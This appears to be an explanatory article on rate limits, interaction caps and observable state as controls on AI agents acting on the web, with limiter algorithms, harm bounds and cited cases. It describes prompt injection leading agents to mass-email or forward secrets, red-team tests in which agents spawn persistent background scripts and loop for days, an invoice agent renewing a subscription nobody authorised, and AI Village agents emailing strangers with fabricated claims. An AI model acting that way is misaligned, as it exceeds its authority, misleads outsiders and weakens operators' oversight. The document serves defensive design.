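# Rate limits, interaction caps and observable state as safety controls for AI systems acting on the open web

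## What are these controls, and why does an AI agent on the web need them?

Rate limits, interaction caps and observable state are three ways to keep an AI agent under human control while it acts on the internet. A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent can take in a given time. An interaction cap restricts a total, such as the number of people the agent can write to in one run. Observable state is the information about the agent that its operators can read while it works, and that they rely on if they have to stop it. Web engineers used all three on ordinary software long before language models existed. The controls matter more now because companies let these models load pages, send messages and spend money without a person involved in each step.

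### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on the product he recommends, defines an agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He says the model's computation affects the world only through tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides each pass through the loop into planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome.

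Suppose the secretary of a chess club asks an agent to find a hall for a dinner in March and to write to the halls that look suitable. The model receives her request and a list of tools for searching the web, loading pages and sending email from her account. Its first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and the words to search for. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness, the software around the model, runs it and puts the resulting list of links into the model's next input. The model then produces another call, perhaps to load the first link, and the harness returns the text of that page. After thirty or forty such rounds, several emails have gone out, and the model writes a closing message to the secretary instead of another call.

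Some of the text that enters the loop comes from strangers. Anyone who owns a hall's web page can hide instructions in it, and the model may follow them. This attack is known as prompt injection. But the agent needs a tool call to send an email or load a page, and software can count, delay or refuse tool calls without interpreting what the model has read.

### Where a control can sit

The secretary wants the agent to write to no more than five halls. She can put that limit in the prompt, and a good model will usually comply, but nothing enforces it. Reid and colleagues list losing track of a task over long contexts among the known weaknesses of language models, and a model can easily lose count of the emails it has sent. Hostile text adds to the risk. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so every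 defence against injection lowers the probability of success without bringing it to zero. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that "Instructions alone are a weak defense" in a passage about a coding agent that finds malicious directions in the files it is working on.

The harness can enforce the same rule. Each time the model calls the email tool, the harness adds one to a counter, and it refuses the sixth call. Text on a web page cannot change the count. But a harness does not by itself isolate the agent, as OpenAI notes. An agent that can also run commands on the secretary's laptop might send mail through another program without increasing the count.

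Brooker proposes enforcing the rules outside the agent. The agent runs in an environment whose network settings block all traffic except through one gateway, which checks each call against a written policy. He gives the example of a shop's refund agent. If the gateway permits only one refund per order, and none above the original price, the shop can work out the most it could lose, whatever customers type into the chat. He accepts that careful prompting makes agents succeed more often, but argues that it isn't enough for safety, because people want agents for their flexibility, and that flexibility is hard to constrain from inside the agent.

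Even a gateway covers only the agent's own calls. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that an agent barred from some action could email a person and persuade them to do it.

The last place to put a control is in the sites and services the agent uses. A hall's booking site can refuse a visitor who loads too many pages, and the secretary's email provider can cap the number of messages sent each day. These limits hold however badly the operator has built the agent. However, they serve the site's interests rather than the secretary's, and each site's owner can count only the traffic that arrives there. If an agent makes three requests to each of two hundred sites, each owner counts only three of the six hundred requests.

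### Who is involved

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, including the tools. The user starts a particular run and sets its goal. Here, "operator" means whoever runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. For a company's customer-service agent, that is the deployer. If the secretary runs the harness on her own laptop, she is both operator and user. For a hosted product, OpenAI makes the platform responsible for the service's security and the customer responsible for deciding which data the agent may access, what authority it has and when someone must approve an action.

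Several parties, including the business an agent deals with, may be able to prevent an agent's mistake, so each can blame the others when it happens. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have not given the assistant the power to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent before selling the ticket.

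Unlike the airline, which sells tickets to anyone who pays, the hall owners who receive a muddled enquiry from the chess club's agent never agreed to deal with the agent, and neither did the people in the secretary's address book. They cannot inspect its instructions or switch it off. Reid and colleagues describe the open internet as having no central governing authority, with many controls beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. The operator's own limits are among the few protections these outsiders have before the first unwanted message arrives.

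### How limits differ from permissions and approvals

A permission determines whether an agent may take a kind of action at all. The chess club's agent, for example, may send email but not delete it. Permissions come first, since an agent that cannot send email needs no limit on sending it. But permissions don't limit how much an agent does. Pomaranski, in *Excessive agency vs. least agency*, written for the security vendor ThreatLocker, observes that the permission that lets an agent send out meeting notes also lets it write to every contact in the address book. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) says more generally that access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

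Limiting how much an agent can do in total requires a record of its past actions, which simple permissions do not need. The sample policy in Brooker's article lets the refund agent issue any refund below 500. It checks the amount of each refund but doesn't count them. If a hostile customer tricked the agent into issuing two hundred refunds of 499, every one would pass, and the shop would lose 99,800. Brooker's other rule, one refund per order, closes that gap, but only if some part of the system records which orders have already had a refund.

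An approval requires a person to review a particular action before it happens, as when the secretary reads each email and presses send. This is often the right control for a payment or a contract, and no rate limit replaces it. But Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many actions quickly cannot consider each one properly, and that approval can become a rubber stamp. Maccherone, in *The Cure for Excessive Agency Is More Agency*, cites data from Anthropic in which users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, and he takes this as a refutation of the whole method. The figure does not show that, because most of those requests may have deserved approval. Still, people who approve nearly every request have little reason to read the next one closely.

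Rate limits and interaction caps require no judgement at the moment of action, so they work at any hour without anyone's attention. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones that fall within the limit. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that renews a lapsing subscription so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the sum is within the limit, so a cap would not block the renewal, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

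A rate limit refills, so an agent held to ten emails an hour can send 240 in a day, whereas a cap of ten applies to the whole run. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can become dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes, so a limit on requests alone leaves most of the activity uncounted. He wants budgets per user and per session, and limits on steps and tool calls. If agents can start other agents, a cap on each one doesn't fix the total, since ten agents capped at five emails each can send fifty. OpenAI tells security teams to check that delegation, as well as execution, has enforceable limits.

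Observable state shows the operator the agent's identity, its permissions, what it has done, what it is about to do and how much of its allowance remains, both during the run and afterwards. It does not restrict the agent. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the work less than requiring approval and can therefore cover many more actions. They add that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that wait for approval. An email to a hall owner does not meet this condition well, because it is hard to take back once sent.

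### The case for limits, as OWASP makes it

The standard case for rate limits on an agent comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It has three root causes: the agent has functions it does not need, permissions it does not need, or too much freedom to act without a check. The preventive measures follow from these causes and include fewer and narrower tools, minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and authorisation in the systems that the agent calls.

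OWASP lists logging and rate limiting separately, as measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused". OWASP reasons that a rate limit reduces the number of undesirable actions in a given period, which improves the chance of discovering them through monitoring before the damage is significant.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email but uses a poorly chosen plugin that can also send it. An attacker writes a message that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. A plugin that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a read-only login or a rule that the owner presses send. Rate limits work best where harm grows with the number of actions. Here, a limit on sending would only reduce the damage, and perhaps not by much, since a single forwarded message could contain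 the password the attacker wanted.

Anthropic's guide draws the boundary differently, using the term "least agency" for the principle that an agent should have no more freedom than its task needs. By Pomaranski's account, this covers what each tool can do, how often, and where, so frequency is part of the power granted to the agent. An operator who follows Anthropic therefore chooses the rate according to the task when setting up the agent, rather than adding it later as a precaution.

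OWASP's August edition of the list (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. The main remedies are still to minimise tools, functions and permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Limits on quantity come under "unbounded consumption", which rose from tenth to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that entry no longer treats a limit on the number of requests as sufficient and adds spending caps and circuit breakers, which halt an agent whose consumption becomes abnormal. The edition's general advice is to limit damage by building the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks".

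The ranking combines a vote among practitioners, which counted for three-quarters of the final order, with incident records, which counted for one-quarter. OWASP's volunteers collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. ReversingLabs reports that the vote counted for more so that one noisy year of data would not overturn the judgement of hundreds of specialists. The vote and the incident data differed sharply in places. For example, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to defenders' existing efforts against it.

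Expert judgement and the record seem to have agreed on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in the September announcement by OWASP (2026) that they matched most clearly on this risk, although Invicti reports full agreement only on the disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency's third place is therefore decent evidence that agents with too much power cause real trouble and that practitioners know it. The ranking doesn't show whether rate limits reduce that trouble, because the exercise didn't test remedies.

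Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disputes the conclusion that people draw from the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that adding gates makes a system less capable and less able to repair itself. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and finding their causes, and quick detection requires observable state. His argument is a stronger objection to approvals and detailed rules than to caps, since an operator can limit an agent to five emails without predicting their contents.

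### Why the controls need each other

If a hidden instruction on a hall's web page makes the chess club's agent email all 400 people in the secretary's address book, the agent will finish in under seven minutes at one message a second. Even with a perfect live record of every message, the secretary can only intervene if she happens to be looking during those minutes. Otherwise, she can only use the record afterwards to find out who received the emails and apologise to them.

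If the agent is limited to ten emails an hour, and she checks the record once an hour and can stop the agent at once, about ten people receive the message. A few more receive it if the limiter is a token bucket, a common design that lets a short burst through first. If she never checks, all 400 people still receive it, over forty hours. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* counts rate limits among the controls that create friction, as opposed to those that make an attack impossible. That is a fair description, since the limit only slows the emails, and the delay is useful when someone uses it to stop the agent.

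A cap of five emails depends less on vigilance. It stops the agent after the fifth email whether or not anyone is awake, as long as every route to sending mail goes through the counter. Someone has to be attentive again if the cap runs out before the work is finished. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should time out periodically until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them. If the secretary keeps granting five more emails without reading the previous ones, her cap becomes a rate limit set by how often she grants them.

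Limits also help the person watching an agent spot problems. A legitimate search for a hall is unlikely to need its whole email allowance in the first two minutes, so an agent that uses it up that quickly is worth checking. A refused sixth call is a clearer signal than anything in forty pages of trace, the ordered record of the agent's calls and results. The secretary gets that signal only if the harness shows her the refusal. If the harness only returns an error to the model, the model may spend the rest of the run trying other ways to send the message.

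## How does a rate limit work, and how much harm can it bound?

A rule such as "twenty emails an hour" doesn't specify when the hour starts or whether all twenty may go out in the first minute. Web service engineers have several standard methods for settling this. These methods all enforce the same nominal rate, but the largest burst of actions they allow can differ by a factor of two.

### Windows

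The simplest method is the fixed window. The limiter counts actions, refuses more once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count to zero when the window ends. A client can exceed the intended rate by acting just before and just after a reset. Kong's *Rate limiting window types*, documentation for a gateway that checks calls before they reach a service, gives the example of a client that sends ten requests in the 59th second under a limit of ten a minute. The counter resets a second later and the limiter accepts ten more, so twenty requests pass within two seconds although neither window contains more than ten.

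*Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the open-source limits library, describes limiters that start the window at the first request instead of on the clock. This barely reduces the maximum burst, because with a limit of ten, one request can open the window, nine more can arrive just before it closes, and another ten can follow immediately.

An exact sliding window has no reset to exploit. The limiter stores the time of every action it admits. With a limit of ten a minute, it accepts a new action only if it has admitted fewer than ten or the tenth most recent is at least 60 seconds old. In an example from the limits library, a client makes one request at 10 seconds, two at 20 seconds, and seven more by 50 seconds. A request at 71 seconds succeeds because the oldest of the ten is 61 seconds old. Another at 72 seconds fails because the tenth most recent is now only 52 seconds old.

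Storing every timestamp takes a lot of storage for a company that counts requests to millions of websites. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes the approximation that the web infrastructure company Cloudflare adopted instead. It keeps only the request counts for the current and previous minutes, and assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spaced. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

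Cloudflare tested the method on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that it wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of them. That is an excellent result for Cloudflare's traffic, but it isn't a worst case. A client that sends all 50 requests in the last second of one minute violates the method's assumption that requests arrive at an even pace. The limiter then admits another request about every 1.2 seconds, so nearly a hundred pass within a minute. The operator of a single agent has little reason to accept this error, because an exact window for twenty emails an hour requires storing only twenty timestamps.

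### The token bucket

A token bucket allows bursts but sets an explicit limit on their size. *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for describing traffic, specifies the bucket by a rate r and a depth b. The bucket holds at most b tokens, which here are permits rather than the units of text that language models process. New permits arrive at rate r, and any that don't fit are lost. Each action uses one permit. If less than one remains, the limiter refuses the action or delays it.

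The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example in which a bucket starts full with four permits and gains one every three milliseconds, while a packet arrives every millisecond. Five packets pass, but the sixth fails because the bucket then holds only two-thirds of a permit. With minutes in place of milliseconds, the same figures describe an agent that may send twenty emails an hour with a burst of four. The burst is useful because legitimate work is uneven. The chess club's agent, for example, may read web pages for ten minutes and then have three enquiries ready to send at once.

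A token bucket lets an agent take at most b + rT actions in any period of length T. The bucket holds at most b permits when the period starts, and at most rT more arrive before it ends. Each action uses one permit, and the agent can't act when none are left. The agent reaches this limit if it has been idle long enough for the bucket to fill and then acts as fast as the limiter allows.

An operator has to know b to use this result. Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, tested this Amazon Web Services (AWS) product, which operators can place between an agent and the tools, models and other agents it calls. Kamino set a limit of two calls a minute, let the gateway sit idle for a while, and then sent calls in quick succession. Fourteen went through in a row, which is seven minutes' allowance. This was one informal test, but an operator who had assumed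 a burst of two would have greatly underestimated b.

Operators can also apply two buckets together, so that an action needs a permit from each. One might allow bursts of five with a refill of twenty an hour, while the other holds a single permit and refills once a minute. The agent can still send five emails, but they now take four minutes instead of a second, so someone may notice the first before the agent sends the fifth.

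### Limits on simultaneous actions

A concurrency limit restricts how many actions are in progress at once. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes the one that the payments company Stripe uses. A customer may have, say, twenty requests in progress, and the next must wait for one to finish. Stripe introduced this limit for requests that take a lot of computing. In the month Tarjan describes, it rejected 12,000 requests, while the ordinary rate limiter rejected millions.

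A concurrency limit does little to control speed. If each request finishes in 50 milliseconds, an agent limited to twenty at a time can still make 400 a second. An email tool usually returns within a second, so a concurrency limit alone would hardly slow an agent emailing everyone in an address book. It improves safety by restricting how many actions have already left the operator's control when something goes wrong.

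### From a rate to a bound on harm

Suppose an agent under a token bucket begins to do harm. After a detection delay D, a person or a monitor recognises the problem, and after a further stop delay S the agent can take no more actions. The limiter admits at most b + r(D + S) actions in that time. A few other calls may have passed the limiter earlier and still be on their way when the first harmful action takes effect. Call their number c. If no single action does more than h of harm, then

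total harm ≤ h × (b + r(D + S) + c).

If a rate limit allows a burst of five emails and refills at twenty an hour, and it takes two hours to detect a problem and another fifteen minutes to stop the agent, the agent can send at most 5 + 20 × 2.25 = 50 emails. This assumes that no emails are already in flight. Without the limit, an agent sending two emails a second would send 16,200 in the same time.

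Faster detection helps more here than a smaller burst. If someone notices after one hour instead of two, the maximum falls from 50 emails to 30, whereas cutting the burst from five to one only lowers it to 46. The burst matters more when the response is quick. If six minutes pass between the first bad email and the stop, the maximum is seven, and five of those come from the burst.

The choice of algorithm matters as well. These are the largest numbers of emails that four limiters, all nominally set to twenty an hour, can admit:

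| Limiter | In any one hour | In 2 hours 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, reset on the hour | 40 | 80 |
| Exact sliding window | 20 | 60 |
| Token bucket, burst of 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Token bucket, burst of 20 | 40 | 65 |

The exact sliding window is the strictest limit over an hour, but over 2 hours and 15 minutes it allows more emails than the small token bucket. Under the sliding window, an agent can send twenty emails at once, twenty more an hour later and another twenty an hour after that, for a total of sixty.

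The bound depends above all on h being finite and known. If a muddled enquiry wastes at most two minutes of a hall owner's time, fifty waste at most an hour and forty minutes. But if any of the fifty could contain the password to the club's bank account, h is at least the balance of the account. The first email may then do all the damage, so multiplying h by fifty does not give the secretary a useful bound. The value of h also has to cover the worst action the agent can take, since an attacker will not choose an average one. Finally, the formula adds up separate harms, which is wrong if they compound. For example, fifty messages to one person can be much more than fifty times as annoying as one.

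D and S likewise have to be the longest delays the operator is prepared to plan for. If two hours is only the usual detection delay, the total can exceed fifty when detection takes longer. If nobody ever notices, D has no upper limit, and the formula gives no bound.

The bound also assumes that every harmful action passes through the limiter and uses a permit, and that the limiter works for the whole period. All the agents must share one bucket, because separate buckets multiply both the burst and the rate. If the limiter queues excess actions instead of refusing them, stopping the agent must include emptying the queue. Otherwise the limiter may keep releasing emails long after the model has stopped writing them.

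### What the limiter counts

An operator can calculate h only if the limiter counts something related to the harm. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists requests, model tokens and concurrent requests as the units for the AgentCore gateway. A request counts as one however much it does. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) notes that a call lasting 50 milliseconds uses the same allowance as one that streams for 90 seconds. A call to an email tool is likewise one request whether the message has one recipient or 400.

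Network engineers already use a simple remedy with token buckets. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a common variation in which a packet uses one permit for each byte. A harness could similarly require one permit for each recipient. With a burst of five, the bucket could never hold enough permits to send an email to 400 people.

A rate limit can bound financial losses in the same way. Suppose the shop in Brooker's example gives its refund agent a bucket of 2,000 permits that refills by 500 an hour. A refund of 499 uses 499 permits, so h is one unit of currency per permit. A hostile customer can then extract at most 3,000 in two hours, however the refunds are divided. For an agent that edits a database, each permit should probably cover one changed record, since a single command can delete ten thousand records.

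It is harder to enforce an exact limit on model tokens, because nobody knows the length of a response in advance. The AgentCore gateway estimates the input before it forwards a request and records the true total after the response, so consumption can temporarily exceed the limit, as AWS warns. When Kamino set a limit of 300 model tokens a minute and sent requests of about 210 each, three went through before the gateway refused the fourth. Requests still in progress when the budget runs out count toward the term c, and a concurrency limit restricts their number.

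A limit on model tokens is a good way to bound the harm from attacks that run up the victim's bills, because each token has a price, so h is known. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists these attacks as "Denial of Cash" and gives the example of trapping the agent in a loop. Tokens are a poor measure of harm to other people, because an agent can write a defamatory post in fewer tokens than it needs to summarise a long report.

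### Whose actions count together

A limiter also needs a key to determine which actions count towards the same total. According to AWS's *LimitEntry*, the key in the AgentCore gateway can be the target service, the tool, the model, the calling account, or a field in the caller's signed login token, such as a user's name or role. An operator can combine several of these.

What a limit protects depends on its key, meaning what the harness counts by. If the chess club's harness counts emails by destination and allows one to each address, no hall owner receives a second message, but the agent can still write to all 400 people in the address book. A limit on the agent's total emails still allows it to send them all to one owner. If the harness counts by session, an agent that can open new sessions gets a full allowance with each one. The secretary therefore needs one limit on the total and another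 on each destination, and the total should be counted against something the agent can't create more of, such as her own account.

In AWS's example of two limits working together, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and each member may make at most 20. A member who has made 20 has to wait, even if the group has 80 left. If the group has used all 100, everyone waits. In Microsoft's gateway for Azure Databricks, a limit on an endpoint applies to all traffic, regardless of the user.

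Agents complicate the use of identity as a key because an agent acting for a user may call other services with a login token that carries the user's identity or with one of its own. AWS explains that with the user's token, the user's limits apply to everything the agent does. With the agent's own token, those limits no longer match, and the operator has to add a limit for the agent itself. An operator who tests with one kind of token and deploys with the other could lose the limit without changing its settings. AWS also advises against keys that take a new value for every request, such as a request number, because each request would start a fresh bucket and the limit would restrict almost nothing.

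Even a well-chosen key fails if the count isn't shared. Desgats points out that a limiter running on one server stops working when requests spread across many. The same happens when an operator runs ten copies of a harness, each with its own counter. A single harness can have a smaller version of this problem when the model issues several tool calls at once. If the harness reads the count, sends the email and only then updates the count, several calls may use the same remaining permit. The harness has to check for the permit and remove it in one step, before sending the email.

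### Refusals and retries

On the web, a service usually refuses excess requests with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may include the number of seconds to wait. In Kamino's test, the AgentCore gateway's refusal identified the limit, the unit that had run out and a waiting time of thirty seconds for a limit of two calls a minute.

Client software often retries automatically when a rate limiter refuses a request. AWS recommends exponential backoff with jitter, in which the client waits longer after each failure and adds a random amount to the wait so that many clients don't retry at the same moment. A harness that does this may never show the refusal to the model, so the tool just appears slow. This is fine for loading pages, but with emails the harness eventually sends every message the limiter refused, including the harmful ones. The bound still holds because it already assumes that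 the agent uses its full allowance.

If the model sees the refusal, it chooses what to do next, so the wording matters. Tarjan advises services to return a message the user can act on. "Wait thirty seconds" is suitable when an agent has hit a rate limit, but it would be a mistake when the agent has reached an interaction cap, because waiting will not help.

Limiters also differ in whether refused requests count toward the limit. In the textbook's token bucket, a refused request uses no permit, so an agent that tries constantly still gets through at the refill rate. Kong's sliding window counts refused requests, so a client that keeps sending above the limit stays blocked until it slows down. This is a nuisance for a legitimate but badly written client, but it helps contain an agent stuck in a loop, since its repeated requests keep it blocked.

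### When the limiter itself fails

A limiter can crash or lose its connection to the stored counts. If it fails open, actions go through uncounted until it recovers. If it fails closed, nothing goes through.

Stripe deliberately designs its rate limiters to fail open. Tarjan recommends ensuring that errors in the limiter never affect customers' requests, and giving engineers switches to turn limiters off if they block traffic by mistake. This makes sense for Stripe because its customers can't take payments while its service is down, and a broken limiter that blocked everyone would cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

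The AgentCore gateway has the same default, although AWS sells it for controlling agents. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says that if the rate limit service is unavailable, or if the gateway can't work out the value of a key, the request proceeds. It tells operators not to "rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary". In its post on configuring the limits, AWS recommends using them to manage traffic and quality of service, and leaves security to authentication, authorisation and firewall rules.

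AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, which announced the feature, makes a stronger claim. It calls the gateway the natural place for limits that "hold no matter how an agent behaves". This is true in the sense that a hidden instruction on a web page can't make the gateway stop counting, but the claim doesn't cover a failure of the gateway's own limiter. If the limiter were down for ten minutes, the agent sending two emails a second would send 1,200 instead of the calculated maximum of fifty.

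Changes to a limit take up to 30 seconds to reach the part of the gateway that handles traffic. An operator can block an agent by setting its rate to zero, but this can add up to 30 seconds to the time it takes to stop the agent. The delay hardly matters for an agent already limited to twenty emails an hour, but an agent with no previous limit could send another sixty in that time. The gateway also measures requests only by the second or the minute, so the lowest whole-number limit above zero is one a minute, or sixty an hour. It can protect a busy service from overload, but an operator who wants a limit of twenty emails an hour has to count them somewhere else.

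For emails, payments and posts, the harness is a good place to enforce the limit. It should fail closed, meaning that it refuses to send if it can't read its count. The chess club loses little if an enquiry goes out an hour late. But failing closed can cause problems when a task is half finished, for example if the agent has cancelled one booking and the limiter then blocks it from making the replacement. The agent can usually keep loading pages safely during a failure, unless it can pass information to a stranger through the addresses it requests. The harness should also save its count to disk. A count kept only in memory is lost in a crash, so an agent that restarts every few minutes would get a full burst each time.

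## What caps do operators put on a run and on contact with people?

Unlike a rate limit, an interaction cap does not refill during a run. How much protection it gives, and to whom, depends on what the harness counts.

### The kinds of cap

| What the cap counts | What it stops | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or tool calls | An agent that keeps repeating a failed action | One call that writes to 400 people |
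| Running time | An agent that hangs, or wanders for hours | Fast actions, such as 1,200 emails in twenty minutes at one a second |
| Model tokens | A large bill from the model's provider | Harm that takes few words |
| Money paid out | Purchases or refunds above a known sum | Actions that cost nothing at the time |
| Changes made | Mass edits and deletions | A single disastrous change |
| Agents started | Agents that multiply | One agent that does all the damage itself |
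| Posts or messages | Floods of text | One message with hundreds of recipients |
| Distinct people contacted | Mass mailing of strangers | Repeated messages to the same person |

The cap on people needs the most bookkeeping. The harness has to store every address the agent has written to, so that only new addresses count toward the cap. It also has to check the copy fields and have a rule for mailing lists, where one address may reach a thousand people. Because this cap allows repeated messages to one person, it works best with a second cap on messages per person. If the chess club's secretary allows five hall owners and two messages to each, the agent can send at most ten emails.

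### Breaking runaway loops

Software that reacts to events can trigger itself. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, has a product called Agentic Workflows that starts an agent in response to events in a project, such as a visitor opening an issue (a public bug report or request). Suppose a team's agent responds to each new issue by opening a follow-up issue. Each follow-up would start the agent again, and the project could fill with issues. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that workflows create issues and comments from a special account whose posts don't trigger workflows, so the first follow-up wouldn't restart the agent.

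The rule covers only that account. If another company's bot answers the agent's comments from an ordinary account, its answers can start the workflow just as a person's would. A team can limit each user to between one and ten runs per window, which lasts an hour by default. This slows the exchange, but two bots at five runs an hour can still go through 120 rounds in a day. GitHub also exempts everyone with write access to the project from the limit unless the team changes the setting, and the team's own bots may well have write access.

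Agents that start other agents are more dangerous because their numbers multiply. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. After five generations, 363 agents have started. In GitHub's product, an agent has read-only access and must ask a separate component to start another agent. By default, this component lets each agent start only one, so five generations produce five agents.

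A chain in which each agent starts one more can still go on forever. A team can end it by setting a date after which the agent won't start. GitHub also accepts a relative limit, such as 48 hours, but describes it as counted from the trigger, so each new agent in the chain might get a fresh 48 hours.

An agent can also get stuck without triggering anything, perhaps by rerunning a test that will never pass. GitHub stops the agent after 20 minutes unless the team chooses another limit. This limit applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't prevent a hundred visitors from starting a hundred agents by opening issues at the same time. Concurrency groups limit each AI engine to one agent job at a time.

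GitHub adds a ten-second wait between agent assignments and a five-second wait between workflow starts, and teams can't turn either off. GitHub says five assignments take about 40 seconds in total, so the wait evidently falls only between assignments and shouldn't affect a workflow that keeps to the default of one. Forty seconds is also too short for most people to notice a problem and act. The waits help spread load across the servers, but a team that wants a person to step in is better served by GitHub's manual review, which holds a sensitive action until a reviewer approves it.

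### Experiments with looping agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that it is easy to put agents into a loop. They set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, with email, chat, permanent storage and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them, including four attempts to start an endless loop.

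In the first attempt, a researcher told an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the researcher arranged for each check to change the file being checked. Ash wrote two background scripts that would run forever and said the setup was complete. In the third, the researcher had Ash compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for a twin's and began posting its source code, but it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

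For the fourth attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and in that time designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than five a minute, so a token budget meant to catch runaway spending could easily miss it. A cap of twenty consecutive messages without a person joining in would have caught it, however few tokens each message used.

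The scripts from the second attempt ran on the server without the model, so a cap on steps or tokens would have applied to the calls that created them but not to anything the scripts did afterwards. An operator has to limit background processes separately or shut down the whole machine when the run ends.

In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the chat, and Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute incoming messages. An agent's promise to stop is therefore less reliable than a harness that stops passing it messages.

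Outsiders can also exhaust an agent's resources by sending it messages. One researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a growing file without telling its owner. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes, which disabled the mail server. None of the caps in the table would have prevented this. The operator needs a separate limit on how much each correspondent can make the agent store.

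Shapira and colleagues looked for individual failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The nine-day exchange also followed an explicit instruction to keep replying, so it isn't evidence that agents start such loops unprompted. An earlier loop had seemed spontaneous, and an alarmed owner shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which prompt injection induced endless loops more than 80% of the time.

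### Budgets and strangers

Loops mostly cost the operator money, and a token cap is a good defence against the expensive ones. It protects outsiders only incidentally, because the number of people an agent can reach within the cap depends on how efficiently it works. An agent that sends mail by reading screenshots of Gmail and clicking buttons needs many model calls for each message. If the operator gives it a script that sends mail with one command, it can reach far more people with the same number of tokens. A cap of five recipients limits the agent to five people whichever method it uses.

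An operator can easily cap a run and forget to cap contact with people. In September 2026, Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One sender reported it had received $4.75, a metered model budget and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It also had three rules: it must not borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. If this account is true, the operator had capped the cost and the running time, but no rule restricted whom the agent could write to. A reader suspected that a person had written the emails, and Schneier conceded this was possible.

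### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much better documented case of agents writing to strangers. In this public experiment, the non-profit Sage has run a growing group of agents every weekday since April 2025 and given them goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities, other NGOs and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. The models were promoting a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and, in a separate campaign, a daily puzzle game. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

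Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had turned down the benefits tool twice, but the agents told other organisations that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally. In the puzzle campaign, the agents were generally accurate at first but gradually began making things up after five to ten emails. A cap of five might therefore have prevented most of the emails and many of the false claims. It would not have prevented every false claim, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start.

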